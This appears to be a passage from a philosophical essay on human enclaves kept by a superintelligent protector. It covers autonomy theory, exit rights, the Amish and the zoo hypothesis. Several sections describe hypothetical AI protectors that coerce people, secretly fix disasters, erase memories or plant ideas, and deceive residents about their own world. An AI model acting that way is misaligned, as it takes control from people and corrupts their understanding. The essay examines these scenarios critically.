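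Walker and Hill accepted that contact had often been disastrous. But loggers, miners and drug traffickers were likely to reach these groups sooner or later without bringing doctors, whereas a government could send interpreters and a medical team to stay for more than a year. Hill had worked for decades with the Aché of Paraguay, many of whom died of respiratory diseases after contact in the 1970s. He believed good medical care could have prevented most deaths of this kind.

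Survival International called the proposal dangerous. Its director, Stephen Corry, argued that first contact commonly kills half of a people or more, and that governments should deal with the threat by removing the invaders. He said that groups whose land is secure seem to do well, and that they should decide whether to make contact. Several Indigenous organisations in the Amazon took the same view.

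The best numbers on the medical question come from *Crash and Rebound of Indigenous Populations in Lowland South America* (2014), by Hamilton, Walker and Kesler. They studied 238 Indigenous populations in Brazil and found that all had suffered heavy losses around the time of contact, but most were growing again within a decade. Because the study covered only populations that survived, it gives too hopeful a picture of what happens after contact.

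Both sides rely on governments that have often failed these peoples. If Brazil or Peru will not pay guards to keep miners out, it seems unlikely to pay doctors to live in the forest for years. Walker and Hill could answer that doctors, unlike guards, would not be needed permanently. But a medical team that leaves early could do far more damage than a guard post that closes for a month. Survival's position seems safer wherever a state can defend the border. Where miners have already arrived, Walker and Hill have the better argument, and Funai's policy allows contact in such an emergency.

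### Choosing isolation without knowing the alternatives

Isolated people often signal that they want to be left alone by shooting arrows at boats and helicopters or leaving crossed spears on a path. Survival International treats these signals as a decision that outsiders must respect. Hill thinks fear explains most of them. He says that people who had once lived in isolation told him they had wanted outside goods and company but expected strangers to kill them.

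The Jarawa offer some evidence for Hill's view. They had fought off settlers for generations. In 1996 villagers found a Jarawa boy named Enmei with a broken leg, and he spent several months in hospital in Port Blair before going home. The following year, groups of Jarawa began coming out of the forest unarmed. Loss of forest and other pressures may have contributed, but Enmei could tell them that outsiders had looked after him and let him leave, which they could not have learned from gifts on a beach. Measles broke out among the Jarawa in 1999.

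A group that walked out of the forest in the Brazilian state of Acre in 2014 had a different reason. Its members told interpreters that outsiders had attacked them and killed many of their older relatives. Isolation had become unbearable, so they hardly chose the modern world freely. In February 2025 a young man from an isolated group walked into a riverside settlement in the state of Amazonas, apparently to ask for fire, and went back to the forest within a day.

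The Sentinelese have never had the chance to compare their island with a town that has a hospital, so their refusal of contact can't be fully informed. It may still be reasonable, given what happened in 1880. Outsiders can't easily supply the missing information, because a visit to explain vaccines could start an epidemic. Waiting also keeps the choice open, since first contact can't be undone. These are good reasons to let isolated people make the first move, although children may die of treatable problems such as infected cuts in the meantime.

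People in an enclave would start with a large advantage, because they would know their protector existed and could ask it about life outside. But an informed choice to leave would depend on its answers, and they would have few ways to check them. The Jarawa heard about the hospital from one of their own, and the enclave's residents might likewise need to hear from people who had left and returned.

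## Can choices matter inside limits set by someone else?

The Sentinelese decide where to fish, whom to marry and when to fire arrows at a boat, all inside an exclusion zone that India set. Their decisions seem as much their own as anyone else's. Whether the same could be true in an enclave depends on what makes a choice a person's own, and on how much freedom people need before their choices are worth much. The most influential account of this is in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), by the legal and political philosopher Joseph Raz.

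### The man in the pit and the hounded woman

Raz thinks of autonomous people as part authors of their own lives. *The Promotion of Individual Autonomy in Environmental Ethics* (Davradou and Wood, 2000) lists his three conditions for autonomy: appropriate mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence, which means that nobody coerces or manipulates the person.

Raz explains the second condition with two stories. A man falls into a pit and spends the rest of his life there. He has enough food and is in no pain, but he can barely move, so he can only decide things like whether to eat now or a little later and whether to scratch his ear. A woman shares a small desert island with a fierce animal that never stops hunting her. Her decisions matter a great deal, but they are all about staying alive. Raz thinks neither of them has an autonomous life, because autonomy requires a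 mixture of large and small choices, including some that necessity does not dictate.

Wall points out in *Autonomy and Options* that the man may have fallen in by accident, without interference from anyone, and he still can't lead his life on his own terms. A protector could therefore keep its promise not to interfere and still leave people without autonomy, if the territory were small and barren enough. Equally, if what matters is having enough options, a limit need not ruin people's choices just because someone else set it.

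### Raz's conditions inside an enclave

Most enclaves would easily meet the first condition. Tegmark's "happiness factory" would not, because its drugs would wear away people's ability to plan. The gatekeeper would also fail this condition for any researchers whose memories it erased.

It is harder to say how many options are enough. Raz suggests that people need options that let them use all the capacities humans have an innate drive to use, such as moving about, using their senses and imagination, feeling affection and occupying their minds. They must also be free not to develop any of these. Almost any habitable enclave would meet this standard. Wall thinks it is too low, because the Old Order Amish seem to meet it even though he believes they offer their members too narrow a range of options.

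Wall also argues that what people need depends on how they have already lived. If a man has built his life around a family farm and it goes out of business, having many other jobs to choose from may not help him. He has lost what Wall calls a vital option, one he needs to go on with the life he chose. Founding an enclave would take vital options from some people and not from others. If the enclave's protector closed off space, a fifty-year-old rocket engineer would lose the point of her career, but her granddaughter might never miss having access to space.

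The granddaughter's contentment does not settle the matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* retells the fable of the fox who stops wanting the grapes when he finds he can't reach them. Philosophers call this an adaptive preference, and they disagree about whether a person can hold one autonomously. But everyone's upbringing makes some lives look attractive and others hardly thinkable. *Artificial Persons* (2026) argues that a definition of autonomy that ruled out such influence would be too demanding for any person, natural or artificial. Most people today don't want to be astronauts either, and nobody thinks that makes them unfree. It would be more worrying if the granddaughter could not find out what lay beyond the border or change her mind about it.

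The third condition, independence, causes the most difficulty. A protector that threatens to destroy any laboratory working on a rival superintelligence is coercing people, however reasonable its motive. Wall doubts that this matters as much as most philosophers think. In his view, a threat makes a person's options worse than a natural obstacle would, but how much worse depends on the person's relationship with whoever makes the threat. A threat from a husband or an employer spoils many other parts of life. If the threat comes from a distant and impersonal government, he thinks the extra loss is "vanishingly small", and people can sensibly plan around the ban as they would around a mountain.

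Wall's argument suits a protector that forbids one thing, says so, and otherwise stays away. It works less well if the residents can't tell what the ban covers. A physicist who doesn't know which experiments the protector might count as dangerous will avoid harmless ones too. Wall also addresses only how good people's options are, not whether they are dominated, which matters here because a protector, unlike a mountain, can decide to change the limits.

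### If only bad options disappear

A kind protector might restrict only what people ought not to do anyway. The philosophers Huw Price and Karina Vold imagine machines that hold people to higher moral standards than people set for themselves, such as by stopping them from favouring their own tribe. They grant that losing the freedom to keep slaves was progress. But they also worry that the machines might restrict people so skilfully that nobody would notice, and they ask whether anyone wants to live in "a well-curated moral zoo".

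Raz's theory gives little support to this worry about the options themselves. He holds that autonomy is valuable only when people use it in pursuit of the good, so they need not lose anything of value when bad options are removed. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* judges this claim too strong, and so does Wall, who discusses the painter Paul Gauguin. In the philosopher Bernard Williams's version, Gauguin abandons his family to paint in Polynesia. He wrongs them, but if someone had quietly prevented him from leaving, he would have lost the chance to lead the life he cared about most. Many important options are, like his, both valuable and wrong, and a protector could not remove the wrong part alone.

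### A protector that secretly prevents disasters

Tegmark's protector god is the hardest case, because its people have sound minds and seem to have every option that people have now. If engineers in such a world find and repair a crack in a dam above a town, they have saved the town, even if the protector was watching and would have repaired the crack had they missed it. Similarly, a swimmer who crosses a bay has still swum it if a rescue boat follows out of sight.

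It is much worse if the engineers miss the crack and the protector repairs it overnight, because the engineers will believe that their methods work and teach them to the next generation. After a few centuries of secret repairs, the people would be badly mistaken about which dams are safe, which treaties hold and which leaders they can trust with weapons. They would still make decisions, but they would base them on a history that the protector had altered.

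Wall describes a person who weighs several options and picks the best, without knowing that it was the only one available. On learning the truth, the person feels that the choice lacked something. Wall concludes that autonomy depends partly on what people could have done if they had decided differently. A parliament that voted against nuclear war under the protector god would likewise have less power than it believed, because it could not have started one even if it had voted to.

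The loss would still be limited. People's choices would decide whom they married, what they built, which books they wrote and how they treated one another, all of which they have reason to care about. The protector could also deflect an asteroid without overriding anyone's decision, though stopping a war would override the decision of whoever started it. The more human mistakes the protector corrected, the fewer human decisions would have consequences.

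Keeping the net secret does separate harm. Trapeze artists know about their net and can decide how much risk to take, but a hidden net deceives people about their own abilities. Deceiving people to steer them is manipulation, which Raz's third condition excludes. Planting an invention in a sleeping woman's mind is worse, because she will take credit for someone else's idea and may build her life around a talent she lacks.

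### Nozick's experience machine

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagines a machine that could give you any experience you liked. You would believe that you were writing a great novel or making a friend while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. Nozick expects most people to refuse to plug in for life. He thinks they want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them, and to be a certain kind of person, which somebody floating in a tank is not. He thinks they also want contact with a reality deeper than anything people have made.

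Unlike people in Nozick's experience machine, the protector god's people have real friends, and other people read their novels. They are wrong only about what would have happened if they had failed. Nozick's argument therefore counts most against achievements whose whole point was to avert a catastrophe. A diplomat who spent forty years on a treaty that the protector had secretly propped up all along would have good reason to feel cheated, but a novelist in the same city would not.

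People's reluctance to plug into the experience machine may also reflect attachment to the life they know. In a survey published in 2010, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine that they had been in the machine all along and could now return to real life. About half preferred to stay. His scenario is closer than the original one to the position of residents who discover a hidden protector. The answers suggest that many people would keep the life they had, but that many others care enough about reality to give up everything familiar for it.

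### Purpose when a better agent could do everything

A protector might make human effort seem pointless just by being able to do everything better, even if it never hid or intervened. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) imagines a "post-instrumental" world, in which nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose. In a review of the book, Hammerton (2024) explains that Bostrom separates two problems. Shallow redundancy means that machines have taken people's jobs, and Bostrom thinks a culture that taught people to enjoy art, sport, nature and conversation could deal with it. Deep redundancy would make even self-improvement unnecessary. Nobody would need to exercise or study, because tiny robots could condition their muscles overnight and an AI could edit knowledge into their brains.

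Bostrom is still fairly hopeful. People could experience intense pleasure and beauty, and AIs could design absorbing challenges for them, which he calls "artificial purpose". The philosopher Thaddeus Metz holds that a meaningful life must actually produce something of value, and that people in deep utopia could not do this. Bostrom asks why loving and appreciating what is good would not be enough. Hammerton replies that Bostrom never says how to weigh a lack of meaning against so much pleasure, and that we would need to know this before calling the trade worthwhile.

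*Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, a review on the blog Overcoming Bias, says the people in Bostrom's utopia also have full and eternal control of their AI. Residents of an enclave would have no control over their protector, but if it kept its promise to stay away, it would not do their work for them. Whether a surgeon's patients survived would depend on her skill. In this respect, an enclave would offer more real purpose than Bostrom's utopia.

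The surgeon might still feel like a child washing up while a parent who could do it in a minute looks on. This feeling seems a poor guide, since hardly any surgeon today is the best in the world, yet their work still saves patients. The patients who die are a more serious problem, because the protector could have saved them. Bostrom is dismissive of the idea that danger is worth preserving. *Book review* (2024) quotes a passage in which he imagines technologically advanced visitors who want to keep Earth's ecosystem in its natural splendour, and who include human psychopaths among the predators to be preserved. He is mocking people who romanticise nature, but his mockery also applies to anyone who would let strangers die so that a surgeon's choices matter.

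Mountaineers who climb without bottled oxygen make the climb harder on purpose, and they take the risk themselves. Residents could similarly vote to refuse the protector's medicines, though they would be deciding for sick people who might disagree. Letting each patient choose would be fairer, but most might choose the protector's medicines, leaving human surgeons with very few patients.

### Nesov's comparison with physics

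Nesov objects to a small enclave because of everything it would leave out, but he does not think a superior mind would make human decisions unnecessary. *Human Agency in a Superintelligent World* (2025) compares a superintelligence to the laws of physics. Everything a person does happens through physics, but when you raise your arm, you still decided to. A superintelligence could likewise foresee your decisions, or carry them out for you, without taking them from you. In his view, you lose your agency only if you lose your influence over what you do.

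The comparison with gravity works for a protector that predicts or assists, but not for one that blocks. Blocking means stopping people because of what they have decided, which gravity never does.

A superintelligence might also change what people want, which Nesov accepts is a real danger. Different events would lead the same person down very different paths, and a superintelligence might be able to alter someone so deeply that they were no longer the same person. Nesov proposes considering all the life histories a person might have had. He discards those in which somebody rewrites the person's brain, because the later decisions belong to somebody else. The remaining histories include some with no superintelligence or swindlers, and others with only mild improvements to the person's ability to think. What the person would decide in these histories, taken together, shows which decisions are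 legitimately theirs. A superintelligence cannot change the result by manipulating the person in real life, and it cannot supply the answer itself, because a process that doesn't depend on how the person would decide is not following that person's decision.

Suppose a woman votes to let the protector run the enclave's hospitals. The vote is hers if she would have voted the same way in most possible histories where nobody steered her, but not if she would have done so only after the protector had spent ten years choosing what she read.

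This is a sensible account of what it means for a decision to be one's own, but the residents could not use it. Only something like the protector could work out how millions of unlived lives would have gone, and it would first have to decide which influences counted as tampering. Nesov wants people inside the histories to settle most such questions, but someone would still have to choose the histories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more modest test from the philosopher John Christman, under which a desire is authentically yours if you did not resist the way you came to have it, or would not have resisted if you had paid attention to it. A resident with accurate records of what the protector had done could at least try to apply this test. Critics object that thorough enough conditioning also removes the urge to resist.

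Nesov accepts that, on his version, humanity could exist entirely within a superintelligence's imagination, with no bodies or territory, and still make its own decisions. Wall borrows from the economist Amartya Sen the idea of a person who always gets what they would have chosen but never chooses, and he thinks such a person lacks control over their life. Nesov could answer that people in the imagined histories really do choose. But if the protector left real people in the enclave and acted on what their imagined counterparts decided, the real people would still have no control.

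### Losing the skill of choosing

One commenter on Nesov's essay thought he had missed the more likely danger that people would defer to the AI and never develop skills of their own, such as controlling their short-term urges. Nesov replied that he was addressing a different claim, that humans would naturally become unnecessary, so he did not answer the objection.

Some philosophers treat autonomy as a set of skills. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Diana Meyers thinks these skills include discovering who one is and directing one's own life, and that a bad upbringing can damage them. The entry also discusses Thomas Hill's example of the Deferential Wife, who buys the clothes her husband prefers, moves to a new city for his job and hardly forms any interests of her own. She does all this willingly. Residents who asked the protector's advice about everything could become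 like her without ever receiving an order.

In *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) simulate this danger with simple learning agents that take an AI's recommendations. The AI is truthful, coerces nobody and tries to do what its user intends, but small random biases can still grow with repetition until the user's range of choices narrows. In some runs the AI changed the user's goals drastically although its influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than the other influences. The simulations show that this is possible, but they don't establish that it would happen to real people. The researchers add that people can go on feeling in control after they have lost it, so asking residents whether they felt free would not reveal the problem.

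A protector that answered no questions could not do this kind of harm. That gives a strict promise of non-interference an advantage over a promise to help, but everyone whom good advice would have saved would go without it.

### Plants and film nights in a nursing home

*The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged* (1976) reports an experiment on whether small choices matter to people who already have food, shelter and medical care. The psychologists Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin worked with two floors of a Connecticut nursing home where staff made most of the residents' decisions. In a talk on one floor, the home's administrator told the 47 residents that they were responsible for themselves. They could arrange their rooms as they liked, decide where to see visitors and pick which of two nights to watch a film, and each could choose a plant to look after. On the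 other floor, the administrator told 44 residents that the staff were responsible for them. They also received plants, but the nurses watered the plants, and staff told the residents which night to see the film.

Three weeks later, nurses' ratings showed overall improvement in 93% of the first group and 21% of the second. Ten people from the first group, and one from the second, entered a contest to guess the number of jelly beans in a jar. The residents' own happiness ratings changed much less. According to the World Database of Happiness' *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)*, the average score rose from 6.31 to 6.65 in the first group and fell from 5.99 to 5.84 in the second, and only about half of the residents answered.

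The study became famous for a finding made 18 months after the experiment. Seven of the 47 residents in the first group had died (15%), compared with 13 of the 44 in the second (30%). But the researchers had made a statistical mistake, and a correction published in 1978 described the difference as only marginally significant. By a standard test, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in eleven. Harvard Magazine's *Mindfulness* (2010) still said that giving residents plants and decisions to make had improved their longevity.

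The experiment had other weaknesses. Langer and Rodin assigned the treatments to whole floors, so one cheerful nurse could have affected everyone on a floor. They also changed several things at once, so nobody can tell whether the choices, the plant or the encouraging talk helped. Later studies have mostly been small. *Effects of a Control-Relevant Intervention on Nursing Home Residents' Perceived Competence*, for instance, compared two groups of 14.

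Around the same time, the psychologist Richard Schulz arranged for students to visit elderly people in a retirement home. Residents who could set the times of the visits did better than those who had no say and no warning, but residents who were only told the times in advance did equally well, so knowing what would happen seemed to help as much as controlling it. After the visits stopped, both groups that had benefited declined. If an enclave's protector gave people control over something and later took it back, they might likewise end up worse off than if they had never had it.

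Together, the studies moderately support the view that control over daily life can matter to people who are already well cared for. They do not support the much stronger claim in *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) that no reward could make up for losing autonomy, since nobody offered the residents a reward to compare with their choices. They also do not show that people need sovereignty, because the administrator ran the home throughout and could have cancelled the film nights at any time. Tegmark's zookeeper could give its humans similar choices, and they might well become livelier and happier while remaining captives.

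## The right to leave and the right to change oneself

The most obvious difference between a contented resident and a comfortable captive is that the resident could leave, even though the two might spend every day in the same way. An exit right here means a right to leave the enclave for somewhere one can live, without unbearable hardship. A self-transformation right is a right to alter one's own body or mind, including beyond the human range. The two rights are connected because someone who wants to become more than human may have to leave the enclave to do it.

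### Leaving and complaining

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that people who are unhappy with a firm, a party or a country can either leave it ("exit") or try to change it by complaining ("voice"). A credible threat to leave makes complaints harder to ignore, but the people who leave first are often those who would have complained most. One of Hirschman's examples was the Nigerian railway, which stayed bad even though its customers could send their goods by lorry. The most demanding customers switched to lorries and stopped complaining, and the lost revenue put little pressure on the railway because the state covered its losses.

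Residents of an enclave might want to escape their own government or their protector. An open border would put pressure on the government, which needs taxpayers and nurses, but not on a protector that needed nobody and so, like the subsidised railway, lost nothing when people left. Hirschman also noted that rulers in Latin America had long encouraged their opponents to go into exile, and a protector that wanted a quiet enclave might likewise be glad to see its boldest critics leave.

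### Communities that anyone may leave

Robert Nozick makes the freedom to leave central to his account of utopia in the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. He asks readers to imagine any world they would like to live in, on the condition that everyone else in it may leave for a world of their own imagining. He calls a world with this freedom an "association" and a world that restricts it an "east-berlin". No monarch could keep exploiting people in an association, because they would all move to an otherwise identical world without the monarch. He thinks the nearest real equivalent is a framework of many different communities that people may join, shape and leave.

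Nozick noticed that whoever imagines a world also imagines its people, and so could make them want above all to live there, "even though in it they are abject slaves". He closes this loophole by excluding worlds whose designers know that their design will cause people to want to stay. A protector that spent a few generations shaping how residents raised their children could afterwards open the border with little risk that many would leave. Under Nozick's rule, their staying would not count in the protector's favour.

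He also lists ways real life falls short of his model. Moving costs money, learning about other places takes effort, and some communities will try to keep their members ignorant of the alternatives. Later in the book he adds that children are a harder problem, because someone must make sure they learn about other ways of life, and their own community may object.

In *Are there any Cultural Rights?*, the political theorist Chandran Kukathas (1992) argues that cultural groups have no special rights as groups, but that individuals may associate on whatever terms they accept. A group can therefore live by illiberal rules, and what it mainly owes its members is the freedom to leave. He does not require the group to prepare them for life elsewhere, but he thinks this freedom is credible only if there is a wider society open to people who leave. In *Exit, freedom and gender* (2013), he adds that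 the right to leave also depends on the character of the group and on the role and status of the person who wants to go.

Susan Moller Okin replied to this kind of view in *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002). She pointed out that in many traditional groups, girls get less schooling than boys, marry earlier and learn to put other people's wishes first, so the members with the most reason to leave are the least able to. They also have less influence at home, because nobody needs to bargain with someone who cannot leave. Some cannot imagine leaving, since everyone they love is in the group.

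Everyone in an enclave might be unprepared to live outside it. A twenty-year-old from a good human school could be as unready for life among superintelligences as a girl who married at fifteen is for life alone in a foreign city. A legal right to leave would do little for either of them by itself.

### Amish children and high school

The U.S. Supreme Court faced Okin's problem in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972). The Amish are a Christian group who live apart from modern society, mostly without cars or television, and end formal schooling after the eighth grade. Three fathers in Green County, Wisconsin, kept children aged 14 and 15 out of high school, although the law required attendance until 16. A local court fined them $5 each.

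The Supreme Court sided with the fathers. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that a year or two of high school would achieve little for the state and could gravely endanger the Amish religion. Wisconsin had argued that children who later left the Amish would be unprepared for life outside. Burger called this argument highly speculative. He saw no evidence that those who left became a burden on society, and he thought employers would welcome their practical skills and reliability.

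This sets a low standard, since a person can be employable and still be shut out of most careers. Justice Byron White agreed with the result but thought the case was close, because some Amish children might want to become nuclear physicists or ballet dancers. Justice William Douglas, dissenting in part, objected that the Court had weighed the parents' interests against the state's and left out the children's. Frieda Yoder, aged 15, had testified that her own religion was her only reason for not going to school, so Douglas agreed with the ruling on her father. Nobody had asked the other two children for their views, and Douglas wanted the Wisconsin courts to hear them.

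Asking the children would have been better than not asking, but a 14-year-old's testimony is weak evidence of a free choice. Frieda had formed her religious views in an Amish home. But a physicist's daughter who wants to study physics has also formed her views at home, and courts don't hold hearings on whether she chose freely.

Burger also gave a reason not to rely too heavily on exit. The Amish of Wisconsin could have moved to a more tolerant state, but he did not accept this as an answer, because forced migration of religious minorities was one of the evils the First Amendment's religion clauses were meant to prevent. By the same reasoning, an enclave's government could not excuse mistreating people by saying they were free to leave.

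### Why most Amish stay

Douglas cited reports that as many as half of the young people left some Amish communities. Far fewer leave now. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) estimates that at least 85% of Amish children join the church as young adults. Greksa and Korbin's *Key Decisions in the Lives of the Old Order Amish* (2002) found that in one Ohio settlement, about 30% of people born between 1928 and 1937 had left, compared with 5% of those born between 1958 and 1967. The share of men who farmed there fell from 31% in 1973 to 17% in 1993, as more took jobs in factories and construction. Fewer young people were leaving even though this shift exposed them to more of the outside world.

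A high retention rate could mean that people like the life or that they are afraid to leave it. Stricter Amish groups keep more of their children. *The Retention of Young People by the Quakers and the Amish* gives 2005 retention rates in Ohio of 97% for the very conservative Andy Weaver Amish, 86% for the Old Order and 60% for the less conservative New Order. In MAP Ministry's *New research shows diversity among US Amish groups*, the sociologist Donald Kraybill says that seclusion and strict rules can make the outside world seem distant and intimidating, which suggests that fear plays some part. But Wang (2015) found that more people left the Amish immediately after the *Yoder* decision let them stop sending their children to high school. If less schooling simply trapped people, fewer should have left. Wang thinks the change helped the Amish exclude people who would have lowered the quality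 of the group.

Amish people can leave fairly easily in early adulthood, before they join the church, but leaving afterwards is much harder. According to Greksa and Korbin, people who never join see less of their families, while those who join and then leave face excommunication and shunning, which often cut them off completely. Even so, ordinary human skills are useful in the world outside, and the demographer Cory Anderson told Penn State that those who leave tend to stay close to Amish populations. People who left a protected human enclave might find that their skills were not useful outside and that they could not live near the community they had left.

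### If 1% leave each year

Suppose an enclave has a million residents, births balance deaths, and 1% of residents leave for good each year. After t years, 1,000,000 × 0.99^t people remain. The population halves in about 69 years and falls to 49,000 after 300 years.

Nobody in this example has broken a promise, and every departure may have been wise, but the enclave can no longer staff a university, then a heart clinic, and eventually a government that does more than run a town. People who wanted to live in a self-governing human society lose it because others used their freedom to leave.

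East Germany lost people at about this rate. More than 2.5 million left for the West between 1949 and 1961, a little over 1% of the population a year, and many were young and skilled. The government responded by building the Berlin Wall, the source of Nozick's term.

However, 1% a year is a very high rate if people mostly decide once whether to leave, as the Amish do. If people live for eighty years and the population is spread evenly across ages, twenty-year-olds make up about 1.25% of it, so losing 1% of the population a year would mean that four out of five of them left. Losing 15% of each generation, as the Amish do, would mean losing about 0.19% a year, and the population would take about 370 years to halve.

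The Amish population is doubling about every 20 years, although Anderson found only 154 people who had joined from outside in 70 or 80 years. Amish women have 6.1 children on average. Ignoring early deaths, a community with families that size could lose two-thirds of every generation without shrinking. At the American average of 1.5 children, it would shrink by a quarter each generation even if everyone stayed. Birth rates may therefore matter more to an enclave's survival than whether its border is open. In a territory that cannot grow, departures might even allow residents to have large families.

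If an enclave started to empty, its government would be tempted to close the border. The people who wanted to stay would have a legitimate grievance, but that would not entitle them to make others stay. A government that held people in to preserve the community would be acting much like the zoos Jamieson describes, which sacrifice individual animals for the sake of the species.

### Rules for leaving

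An enclave could instead regulate how people leave, for example by offering residents an informed choice at adulthood, with lessons about life outside and money for the journey. Young residents would also need to hear from people who had left and come back, as the Jarawa did from Enmei. This rule answers Okin best, but it would carry a risk that the Amish feared. John Hostetler, an expert on Amish society, testified in the Wisconsin case that compulsory high school would ultimately destroy the Old Order Amish community as it then existed. Similarly, if an enclave taught its children to thrive among superintelligences, few of them might want to stay.

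A right to return would make leaving less frightening, so more people might leave, but fewer would leave permanently. If half of those who left in the example came back, the net loss would be 0.5% a year and the population would take about 138 years to halve. The right is harder to grant to someone who has changed while away. An enclave that banned enhancement could not readmit someone far more intelligent than everyone else without giving up the ban. It could ask her to reverse the changes first, but she might then lose most of what she now knows and cares about.

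Whole communities could also leave together, as Liechtenstein's constitution allows its communes to attempt. People would then take their friends, language and institutions with them. The Amish do something similar within their own society by founding new settlements, 43 of them in the year to June 2026. A common reason for founding one is to resolve conflicts over leadership. Greksa and Korbin found that between 14% and 20% of adult children moved to another settlement, some of them probably to live under stricter or looser rules. These people changed their local rules without giving up Amish life, and an enclave made up of many self-governing towns could offer its residents the same choice. Leaving as a group is harder on minorities. If 60% of a town votes to leave the enclave, the other 40% must either move out of the town or leave the enclave with it.

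Any of these rules would also have to specify what people may take with them. In 1970 the Supreme Court of Canada refused to give two men expelled from a Hutterite colony a share of its property. Hutterites are a Christian group that owns goods in common. If people leave an enclave with nothing, those who stay gain from every departure and might be tempted to drive others out. In the example, each remaining person would have twice as much land after 69 years. Letting people take their share would remove that temptation, but the enclave's resources would then halve along with its population.

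### The freedom to change one's body and mind

In *Morphological Freedom*, Anders Sandberg (2013) defends a right to modify oneself as one wishes. He starts from the rights to live and to seek happiness. Both require the freedom to act, which is worth little to people whose bodies someone else controls. Thinking depends on the brain, so he concludes that freedom of thought also covers changes to the brain. The right is a negative one, which means that if Sandberg wants green skin, others may not stop him but don't have to help him get it.

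The right to change oneself also protects people who don't want to change. Sandberg imagines an official who tries to save money by pressing cures on disabled people, some of whom see their disability as part of who they are. A protector that improved people against their will would violate this right as clearly as one that forbade them to improve themselves.

Sandberg writes that no social circumstances can justify overruling the right to change oneself, though he discusses only informed, consenting adults and sets aside deliberate changes to the brain's motivational systems as a hard case. The New Atlantis called the idea an attempt to push modern liberalism to its "furthest logical extreme".

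Sandberg would leave such decisions to individuals because an individual's mistakes affect mainly that individual, while a government's affect everyone. This is true of green skin, but not of extreme enhancement. A resident who made herself a thousand times more capable than her neighbours could ruin all of them by mistake. Even if she were kind and careful, she would be their master in Sparrow's sense. An enclave could therefore ban extreme enhancement to protect residents' freedom by preventing any of them from becoming master of the others, which is a better reason than preserving human nature.

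### Living beside the Minds

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Amputation of Destiny* (2008) is about the Culture, a society in Iain Banks's science fiction novels that many readers consider a utopia. Its people are healthy, rich and free, live for about 400 years, and share their world with the Minds, superintelligent machines that run the large ships and population centres. Yudkowsky's chief complaint is that the Minds have replaced humans as the main characters, and he would still object if they never meddled in human affairs. He compares them to Aslan, the lion in C. S. Lewis's Narnia stories, who defeats the White Witch himself while four human children are "just along for the ride". Yudkowsky concludes that people need "a destiny to make for themselves", and that superintelligences should either stay off their playing field or share it only with people who have a different emotional make-up.

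An enclave whose protector stayed outside would give people the separate playing field Yudkowsky wants. But he finds it strange that the Culture's people never become more intelligent as they age. He thinks they should grow into Minds themselves, at whatever pace makes for a good life. He would presumably welcome the enclave's border but object to a permanent ban on enhancement.

A commenter asked how he would stop one person from racing ahead. Among six billion people, somebody would want to become a Mind immediately, and everyone else would then live in the shadow of a former neighbour. A speed limit would prevent this, but the commenter found it morally odd to restrict one person's intelligence because others were not ready for it.

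A right to leave would ease this conflict. People who wanted to change quickly could do so outside, where superintelligences already live, and the rest could stay inside and change at their own pace. The novels allow something like this. A reader posting as conscious bob replied to Yudkowsky that people join and leave the Culture all the time, and that it occasionally splits.

### A ban that residents chose

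Suppose the residents vote to forbid enhancement, as the people of Tegmark's human-only zones did. If those who disagree can leave and change elsewhere, the ban is like the rules of a monastery. A dissenter may have to give up her home, which is a serious loss, but she is not a captive. If she can't leave, the majority is confining her to a body and mind that she wants to change, and the vote is little comfort to her. Pettit might still deny that the majority dominates her, provided she shares equally in control of the law. Sandberg would say that no majority has the authority to decide this for her.

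The residents must also be free to vote against the ban on enhancement. If the protector would destroy any laboratory that worked on enhancement, residents who voted for the ban would be like Wall's person who picks the best option without knowing that it is the only one. They could ask the protector what it would do if they repealed the ban, but they could test the answer only by repealing it.

The founding generation's vote is a poor justification for the ban on enhancement once everyone who voted has died. The ban could lapse every 25 years unless voters renewed it. Voters who had never met an enhanced person might renew it out of habit, so the right to return would matter here too, even if it allowed enhanced people only short visits.

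### Nowhere else to go

An exit right is worth much less if one protector rules everything outside. A woman who left the enclave would get away from its government, neighbours and customs, but she would move from the one place where the protector had promised not to interfere to a place where it had promised nothing. She might become healthier and more intelligent outside, but she would still be in the protector's power, like a worker who can resign from any job in a town where one company owns every business. Kukathas makes the right depend partly on the society that a person would enter, and here there might be no society to enter. Tegmark's machine zones, which have many competing owners, would come closer to giving her a real choice, as long as one of the owners would accept her.

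It is less clear whether people need a way out at all. John Locke imagined a man who is carried, fast asleep, into a locked room with somebody he longs to talk to. He wakes and gladly stays, although he could not leave if he tried. An enclave whose protector turned people back at the border would be like that room, however few of its residents wanted to go. If the protector stopped nobody but humans could not live anywhere outside, the residents would have fewer options than they might like, but the protector would not be confining them, and they could still govern themselves. Humanity has always lived like this. People can't yet settle beyond the Solar System, but hardly anyone calls it a prison, because as far as anyone knows, nobody is keeping them in.

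## The zoo hypothesis: aliens who watch and do not interfere

A few scientists have suggested that aliens may be watching over the Solar System. In *The Zoo Hypothesis* (1973), the radio astronomer John Ball proposed that intelligent life may be almost everywhere and leaves us alone because it has set us aside "as part of a wilderness area or zoo". If he was right, humanity has always lived in an enclave without knowing it. Ball was trying to solve an astronomical puzzle, and most of the debate since has been about whether such an arrangement could last.

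### Why nobody seems to be there

The puzzle is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked "Where is everybody?" during a conversation at Los Alamos in 1950. Crawford (2026) sets out the reasoning in *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches*. The galaxy's rocky planets are about 7 billion years old on average, while the Solar System is 4.5 billion years old. If technology usually takes as long to appear as it did here, the typical civilisation should have a head start on us of about 2.5 billion years.

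*Searching for Extraterrestrial Civilizations* (Kuiper and Morris, 1977) argues that nuclear fusion could drive ships at a tenth of the speed of light, fast enough to cross the galaxy, and so reach us, in about a million years. It concludes that the galaxy must be either almost empty of technological civilisations or extensively colonised.

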